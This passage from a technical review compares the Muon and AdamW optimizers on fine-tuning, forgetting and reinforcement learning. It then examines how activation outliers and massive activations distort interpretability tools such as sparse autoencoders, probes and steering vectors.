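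*Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge, 2026), a study from Baseten, also found little harm in practice. On four customer datasets, Muon reached a slightly lower validation loss than AdamW at about a third of the learning rate. Answer quality was about equal, and the Muon models kept more of their general ability to follow instructions.

In all of these studies, Muon fine-tuned Muon-pretrained models about as well as Adam or better. The results for AdamW-pretrained models varied with the task and the learning rate. Switching to Muon hurt performance most clearly when researchers fine-tuned on a single narrow subject, especially mathematics.

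### Whether Muon-pretrained models transfer better

The second conflict is over which optimizer produces better pretrained models. Ruan, Zhang and colleagues found that features learned with Muon transferred better to new tasks, whereas Li and colleagues found that models pretrained with AdamW were better after fine-tuning once they had seen enough data. Li and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the small amount of data in the earlier experiments, since they also found Muon ahead when data was limited.

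This is plausible, but the studies also measured different things. Ruan, Zhang and colleagues reported only performance on the new data, so a model that learned the task well and forgot a lot would still score well. They also froze the features in their image models, which rules out forgetting altogether.

The amount of data cannot be the whole explanation, because Zhao and colleagues found the opposite trend. When both stages used the same optimizer, Muon's lead on the benchmarks grew from 3.0 points after 24 billion tokens to 5.6 points after 193 billion. The longer run used about 160 tokens per parameter, far beyond the crossovers that Li and colleagues found for their largest models.

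Forgetting may account for some of this. Zhao and colleagues did not combine learning and forgetting into a frontier, and their benchmarks test the skills taught in fine-tuning. But at 24 billion tokens, their Muon-pretrained model also forgot less. In their pretraining runs, Muon's lead in validation loss grew from 0.048 to 0.064 nats with more data, while Li and colleagues describe a shrinking lead. The two groups used different learning-rate schedules and hyperparameters, so the crossover may depend on the training recipe as well as the optimizer. Measuring frontiers for Zhao and colleagues' models would test this.

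The type of task also matters. Liu, Wang and Zhang compared Muon in both stages with AdamW in both. Muon had a much better frontier on general instructions, a slightly better one on programming and a slightly worse one on mathematics, even though it had started with a lower loss on all three.

They suggest that models trained with Muon memorize examples before learning the patterns in them. To test this, they trained models on a mixture of ordinary text and text with its tokens in random order, which a model can only memorize. On the shuffled text, models trained with Muon correctly recalled 65.0 percent of next tokens, compared with 55.8 percent for AdamW. On the ordinary text, the figures were 88.9 percent for Muon and 90.1 percent for AdamW. Training loss was also much lower with Muon, so those models may simply have been at a later stage of training. Still, the pattern resembles the results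 of Dragutinović and colleagues, whose Muon-trained networks fitted the training combinations but missed the shared rule.

### Reinforcement learning

Many models also go through reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers or actions and training makes the successful ones more likely. Zhao and colleagues used it to train their 1.2-billion-parameter models and two Qwen models on mathematics. AdamW and Muon did about equally well, regardless of which optimizer had been used in pretraining.

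This experiment also raises doubts about the spectral explanation of mismatch. Muon's total weight changes had a stable rank between 359 and 656, compared with 5 to 19 for AdamW. If spreading a change over many directions were harmful by itself, Muon should have caused much more forgetting, but the differences in forgetting between the optimizers were mostly within the variation between runs. Forgetting depended more on how far the model's output probabilities had moved. But the updates in reinforcement learning are small, so a mismatch might do little harm in this setting.

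Ruan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Muon Help Agentic Reinforcement Learning?*, trained Qwen2.5 models to carry out household tasks in a text-based simulation. With one training method, a high learning rate for Muon raised the smallest model's success rate late in training from 29 to 55 percent. However, Muon's updates were 3.5 times as large as AdamW's, and the gain disappeared when the researchers made the updates equally large. In a model with 3 billion parameters, tuning AdamW's learning rate nearly closed the gap in learning speed with Muon. The researchers also cite Fan and colleagues' finding that ordinary Muon can fail in reinforcement learning because it strengthens gradient directions that consist mostly of noise.

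### Outliers as a possible cause

None of these studies tested whether activation outliers cause the mismatch. They explain it by the spectra of the weights, the robustness of the predictions, the learning rate or the sparsity of the activations.

The sparsity explanation comes closest to outliers. Liu, Wang and Zhang measured each activation vector x of width d by

‖x‖₁ / (√d ‖x‖₂)

which is 1 when all entries are equally large and lower when a few dominate. AdamW-trained models had lower values than Muon-trained ones, especially for the inputs of linear layers, and the paper interprets this as sparsity. Outliers have a similar effect on the measure. A vector with 999 entries of size 1 and one of size 30 scores 0.75, while a vector with half its entries at zero and the rest equal scores 0.71. The measurements therefore cannot tell whether AdamW's models had many inactive coordinates or a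 few very large ones.

Their theory also suggests how outliers could make a model fragile. They approximate the forgetting caused by a fine-tuning change ΔW to a weight matrix as the average of ½‖ΔWx‖² over pretraining inputs x. Under this approximation, changing a weight that multiplies a coordinate of size 30 does 900 times as much damage as making the same change to a weight that multiplies a coordinate of size 1. This would apply to any optimizer, so it does not by itself explain why Muon would do more damage than Adam.

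Muon is rotation-equivariant, so the alignment of outliers with residual coordinates cannot be the reason it does worse on an Adam-pretrained model, except through its effect on the embeddings and normalization gains that AdamW still trains. The alignment could still help Adam, which favours the same coordinates.

Testing this would take fairly little compute. Researchers could fold an Adam-pretrained model's normalization gains into its weights and rotate its residual stream to remove most of the coordinate outliers there. They could then fine-tune the original and rotated models with both Adam and Muon. Muon should do about equally well on both models. If Adam lost its advantage on the rotated model, the alignment with coordinates would be part of the mismatch. If Adam kept it, the mismatch would have to come from something else, such as the spectra of the weights or the hidden neurons,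 which this rotation leaves unchanged.

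## What this means for interpretability

Interpretability researchers try to work out how a trained network produces its outputs, usually by finding meaningful patterns in its activations. Some methods examine individual coordinates, which makes sense only if those coordinates are special compared with other directions. Others search for directions and should work with any choice of axes, but a few very large activations can still distort their results.

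### What each method assumes about coordinates

| Method | What it examines | Needs special axes? |
|---|---|---|
| Reading or zeroing a residual coordinate | One entry of the residual stream | Yes, and only training can create them |
| Reading or zeroing a feed-forward neuron | One number after the layer's nonlinear function | Yes, and the nonlinear function creates them |
| Linear probe | A direction that predicts a label from the activations | No |
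| Steering vector | A direction that researchers add to the activations to change the model's behaviour | No |
| Sparse autoencoder (SAE) | Many learned directions, only a few of them active at each token | No |

If training doesn't make any coordinate of the residual stream special, reading a single coordinate is like reading a random direction. In a model of width 1,000, zeroing that coordinate removes only about a thousandth of each feature's squared length, so a small effect is weak evidence about what the model represents.

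An SAE rebuilds an activation vector as a weighted sum of learned directions, called features. It has more features than the vector has entries, but most get a weight of zero. McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, found evidence that such directions do not depend on particular axes. After fitting a single rotation between two independently trained models, McCann could transfer SAE features and steering vectors from one to the other without retraining. The models ranged from a two-layer transformer to Pythia-70M.

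McCann describes the rotations as essentially uniformly random, but de Varda and colleagues found a slight preference for the stored coordinates in Pythia models. Both can be right, because a few special coordinates out of 512 would hardly change the overall statistics of a rotation.

### Feed-forward neurons

The neuron basis is privileged under any optimizer, including Muon, but a neuron need not have a single meaning. *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic's Dictionary Learning Paper* trained an SAE on the neurons of a one-layer language model. Kurtosis confirmed that the neuron basis was privileged, but only 4 percent of the SAE's features could be explained well by a single neuron. Another 4 percent needed two to ten neurons, and the remaining 92 percent were spread over many.

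Later studies found more structure in single neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues, in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, report that feed-forward neurons are as sparse a basis as SAE features. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, examined 13 transcoders, which are sparse substitutes for feed-forward layers. Some features read from and wrote to nearly the same directions as a single neuron. These "neuron features" were a minority of the dictionary but accounted for about half or more of feature activations in late layers.

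The results differ partly because one study counts features and the other also weights them by how often they are active. Neuron features were also rare in early layers, and the SAE came from a model with only one layer. In late layers, neurons were about as easy to interpret as transcoder features, but only at their strongest activations. Over their full range, single neurons still responded to several unrelated things.

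None of these studies varied the optimizer. Adam favours the stored axes of both the hidden neurons and the residual stream, so it might make neurons easier to interpret than Muon does. Nobody seems to have tested this.

### How one large coordinate distorts similarity

Suppose two vectors of width 1,000 both have 30 in the first coordinate, and their other 999 entries are +1 or −1, chosen independently at random. Cosine similarity, a standard measure of how alike two vectors are, divides their dot product by the product of their lengths. The shared coordinate contributes 900 to the dot product, and the products of the other entries nearly cancel when summed. Each squared length is 900 + 999 = 1,899, so the cosine similarity is about 900/1,899, or 0.47, compared with about 0 without the shared coordinate.

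Reconstruction error has the same weakness. A method that returns 30 in the first coordinate and zero everywhere else captures 47 percent of the squared length, even though it loses everything that distinguishes the two vectors.

In *All Bark and No Bite*, Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) measured this distortion in four language models. They computed the cosine similarity of many random pairs of tokens, removed the coordinates that contributed most, and computed it again. The table shows how much of the original variation in similarity the remaining coordinates explained in each model's final layer. For comparison, it also includes word2vec, an older method that gives each word one fixed vector.

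| Model | One coordinate removed | Three coordinates removed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 82% | 23% |
| BERT | 21% | 21% |
| RoBERTa | 57% | 30% |
| XLNet | 3% | 2% |
| Word2vec | 99.8% | 99.3% |

In XLNet, one of the 768 coordinates almost entirely determined cosine similarity. The coordinates that dominated similarity were not the ones whose removal changed the models' predictions most. Standardizing the activations (subtracting each coordinate's mean and dividing by its standard deviation) brought cosine similarity closer to human judgments of word similarity.

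Rotating the vectors doesn't change their lengths, their cosine similarity or the squared error. If an optimizer spread the same large component over all the coordinates, kurtosis would fall to about 3, but the cosine similarity in the example would still be 0.47. The problem would be harder to notice because no single coordinate would stand out. Subtracting the mean vector would still remove a constant component, but rescaling each coordinate would no longer suppress a component that varies between tokens.

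An optimizer therefore helps these methods only if it shrinks the large component, rather than just moving it off the axes. The evidence that optimizers do this is mixed. In the toy task of Guo and colleagues, SGD kept the first token's vector at a normal length, and the Muon-based recipe of Park and colleagues prevented massive activations. But in the experiments of He and colleagues, token vectors were more similar to one another in the SOAP models than in the Adam models, even though the SOAP models had lower kurtosis.

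Massive activations can also distort steering vectors. Suppose researchers average a model's activations over all tokens in each of two sets of prompts, then use the difference as a steering vector. In Llama 2 7B, one coordinate can reach 2,622 at the first token. If the prompts are 50 tokens long in one set and 100 in the other, that token alone adds about 52 to one average and 26 to the other. The difference in prompt length therefore adds about 26 to one entry of the steering vector, while the model's median activation is about 0.2.

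### Sparse autoencoders and the two kinds of outlier

Outlier features and massive activations affect SAEs differently. Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, studied coordinates that are large and nearly constant. An SAE feature becomes active when the dot product of its weights w with the activation x is large enough. With μ for the average activation,

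w · x = w · μ + w · (x − μ)

If μ is very large, the constant first term decides the outcome. A feature pointing away from μ never becomes active, whatever the text, and researchers call it dead. Simon and colleagues measure the problem by γ, the length of μ divided by the length of the vector of standard deviations. For an SAE that has not yet been trained, they derive the share of features that stay negative on all of 100,000 tokens as

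Φ(−4.26/γ)

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of a standard Gaussian. A constant outlier of 30 among 999 coordinates of size 1 gives a γ of only 0.95, so almost no features die this way. With γ = 10, about a third do.

Constant outliers mattered most in biological models. In AlphaFold3, which predicts protein structures, 98 percent of features were dead at the start, and subtracting the mean reduced this to under 5 percent. The subtraction made little difference for GPT-2 and Pythia, where few features died anyway.

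GPT-2 nevertheless had a different serious problem. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) trained SAEs on the middle layers of ten language models after subtracting the mean. Massive activations occur at only a few tokens, so subtracting the mean does not remove them. In these models, 70 to 99.9 percent of the remaining variance lay along a single direction, the first principal component.

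If w₁ is that direction's share of the variance, the error that researchers usually report is

total error = w₁ × (error along the direction) + (1 − w₁) × (error elsewhere)

where each error is the fraction of variance left unexplained. SAEs reconstruct the dominant direction almost perfectly, so the first term nearly vanishes. In Qwen-2.5-7B, 1 − w₁ is about 0.0011. The SAE therefore explained 99.96 percent of the total variance while missing 33 percent of the variance outside the dominant direction.

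Massive activations also distorted estimates of which features matter. Delisle and Tan ranked features by how much the loss rose when they set each one to zero, then trained new SAEs with different random seeds. In five models, only 5 to 11 percent of the 50 most important features reappeared in another run, compared with 47 to 63 percent of all features. Many combinations of features can add up to the same large component along the dominant direction while their other parts cancel. The usual training objective does not distinguish among these combinations, and zeroing one feature breaks the cancellation. A feature can therefore look important only because of how a particular SAE divided up that direction.

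Removing that direction before training the SAE and adding it back to the output raised the share of top features that reappeared from 4–39.5 percent to 73–99.5 percent in the affected models. The new features were also more useful for changing behaviour. In Pythia-1.4B, modifying five top features to switch the model's preference between "is" and "are" never worked with the original SAE, but it worked in 37.5 percent of cases with the new one.

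Some SAE researchers already limit the problem by preprocessing activations. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) rescales every activation vector to length 1, so a token with a massive activation counts no more than any other. When Delisle and Tan tested the resulting GPT-2 SAEs, the error outside the dominant direction was 1.03 times the total error on the rescaled activations and 10.9 times on the original ones.

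Massive activations seem to be the bigger problem for SAEs on language models. With ordinary softmax, OrthoAdam greatly reduced GPT-2's outliers at most tokens but left large ones at the first token. A training change like this could improve average kurtosis and still leave SAE scores misleading.

### Side effect or function

A coordinate with unusually large activations invites two interpretations. It may be an accident of training, or the model may use it for something.

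The rotation experiments support the first view, since the rotated models lost no performance. Elhage and colleagues call the preference for certain coordinates "a side effect more than it is necessary". But Dettmers and colleagues found that zeroing outlier coordinates raised perplexity by at least 600 percent. Simon and colleagues also cite recent work in which outlier coordinates act as rescaling factors that stabilize training. They can do this because normalization divides by the length of the whole vector, so a large coordinate shrinks all the others. In the earlier example, adding the coordinate of 30 shrinks every other normalized entry by about 27 percent.

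In a GPT-2-sized model trained with the modded-nanogpt code, coordinate 275 of the residual stream came to represent uncertainty about the next token. When the activation vector lies entirely along this coordinate, the model gives each token a probability close to its overall frequency, regardless of context. Neurons that respond to a particular fact can make the prediction more confident by reducing the activation along it.

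Coordinate 275 took on this role by chance at initialization. The word "the" made up 3.4 percent of the training tokens, and the most extreme value in its random starting embedding, −3.72, was in that coordinate. In the first step, the output head learned to associate negative values there with the common words that follow "the". In the second, the feed-forward layers pushed 98 percent of activations further in the negative direction, and the cycle repeated. The head had no bias terms in which to store the word frequencies directly.

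The optimizer matters for interpreting this result. Modded-nanogpt is the code for the NanoGPT speedrun, the competition that brought Muon wide attention, according to Dragutinović and colleagues. If these runs used Adam for the embeddings and head, as is usual with Muon, both optimizers shaped coordinate 275.

Initialization alone probably cannot explain why coordinate 275 became so dominant, because it started with only about 2 percent of the squared length of the embedding for "the". A fully rotation-equivariant optimizer would have strengthened the whole direction, and coordinate 275 would have remained a small part of it. Adam's updates to the head and embeddings could have concentrated the direction in a few coordinates, but testing this would require training those matrices with another optimizer.

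The two interpretations are compatible. A model may need a direction that represents uncertainty or rescales its activations, and that direction may align with a coordinate only as a side effect. Elhage and colleagues showed only that the alignment is unnecessary. A large coordinate is therefore a useful clue to where a function might be, but it may not contain the whole function. In the GPT-2-sized model, the best direction for complete uncertainty was divided among three coordinates, with only about half of its magnitude in coordinate 275.

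Zeroing a coordinate can also exaggerate its importance. Llama 2 7B broke down when Sun and colleagues set its massive activations to zero, but not when they fixed them at their average values.

### Geometry relative to the predicted token

In exploratory work posted in August 2026, Guda proposed that some directions are privileged because of their content rather than their alignment with fixed coordinates. The method takes the output head's vector for the token the model is about to predict, removes that direction from the activations, and sorts the remaining directions by how much they vary between prompts.

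In ten instruction-tuned models, the group of directions with the most variation had an effective dimension of about four, which did not grow with model width. When Guda scrambled these directions during text generation, the output changed after about one token on average, compared with 23 tokens for a random set of directions. Scrambling them also changed the kind of response more often than scrambling the next group did.

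Part of this could be because scrambling high-variance directions changes the activation more than scrambling random ones. The prediction direction is also closer to the main directions of variation than expected by chance. Guda emphasizes that it is 84 to 87 degrees from them, but in a model of width 4,096, the angle between two random directions typically differs from a right angle by only about one degree.

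This structure is not a privileged basis in the sense of special coordinate axes. If we rotate the residual stream and the weights together, the predicted token's vector and the directions of variation rotate with them. A rotation-equivariant optimizer could therefore produce the same structure, but Guda did not compare optimizers.

### Comparing Adam and Muon directly

There seems to be no published comparison of SAEs, neurons or circuits between language models trained with Adam and those trained with Muon. The closest evidence comes from small transformers that learn modular arithmetic, such as adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after division by 97. Earlier research found that trained networks solve this task by representing numbers as waves of a few frequencies.

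In *The Active Ingredient in Muon's Grokking*, Wang (2026) found that the number embeddings were concentrated in a few frequencies with AdamW but spread almost evenly across frequencies with Muon. They scored 0.085 and 0.022, respectively, on a measure of concentration. If this measure is the usual sum of squared shares, AdamW's score corresponds to about 12 equally strong frequencies, while Muon's is close to the minimum, which would mean all 48 were equally strong. AdamW trained the embeddings in both cases, so the difference must have come indirectly from how the other matrices were trained.

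The result suggests, but does not establish, that the optimizer can change how a network solves a task. Wang calls the measure a coarse proxy. An even spectrum could also be left over from the random initial embedding. Wang argues against this because the embedding changed by about 99 percent of its initial length under both optimizers. But shrinking the initial embedding almost to zero would produce the same figure without changing the relative strengths of its frequencies.

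A common test keeps only the frequencies that match the task and checks whether the network still answers correctly. Janati, El Maghraoui and Belfatmi (2026) showed in *Post-Grokking Collapse at the Representation–Readout Interface in Muon-Trained Transformers* that this filtering averages over all inputs with the same answer, so even a lookup table of memorized examples can pass.

Their experiments also show that a linear probe can succeed even when the network itself fails. Five Muon-trained networks learned the task and then suddenly lost accuracy, but new linear classifiers trained on their activations still answered 98 to 100 percent of unseen examples correctly. The activations still contained the information, but the networks' own output layers, trained with AdamW, no longer used it properly. Most of the damage came from the output layer's last update acting on a very large average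 activation.

Any comparison between language models would have to control for training settings other than the optimizer. *Weight Decay Shapes Representation Geometry* trained 64 small vision transformers and found that weight decay affected SAEs more than any other setting in the study. Muon and AdamW runs often use different weight decay, so a difference between their SAEs might not come from the update rule.

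### Superposition without outliers

Removing outliers does not remove superposition, which is the main reason researchers use SAEs. A network in superposition represents more features than it has dimensions, so it must represent them as overlapping directions. In 1,000 dimensions, only 1,000 directions can all be perpendicular, but far more can fit if each pair may overlap slightly. Two random directions in that space typically have a cosine similarity with a magnitude of about 0.03.

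Rotating an Adam-trained model's residual stream can remove its coordinate outliers, but it preserves the angle between every pair of features, so superposition is unchanged. A model without outliers may be harder to interpret one coordinate at a time, because each feature can be spread over all the coordinates. Ruan and colleagues found a higher effective rank with Muon, which could reduce the overlap between features, but they did not measure that overlap.

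In Delisle and Tan's experiments, removing the dominant direction from the activations made the most important SAE features much more reproducible, but even then only 44 to 68 percent of all features reappeared in another run.
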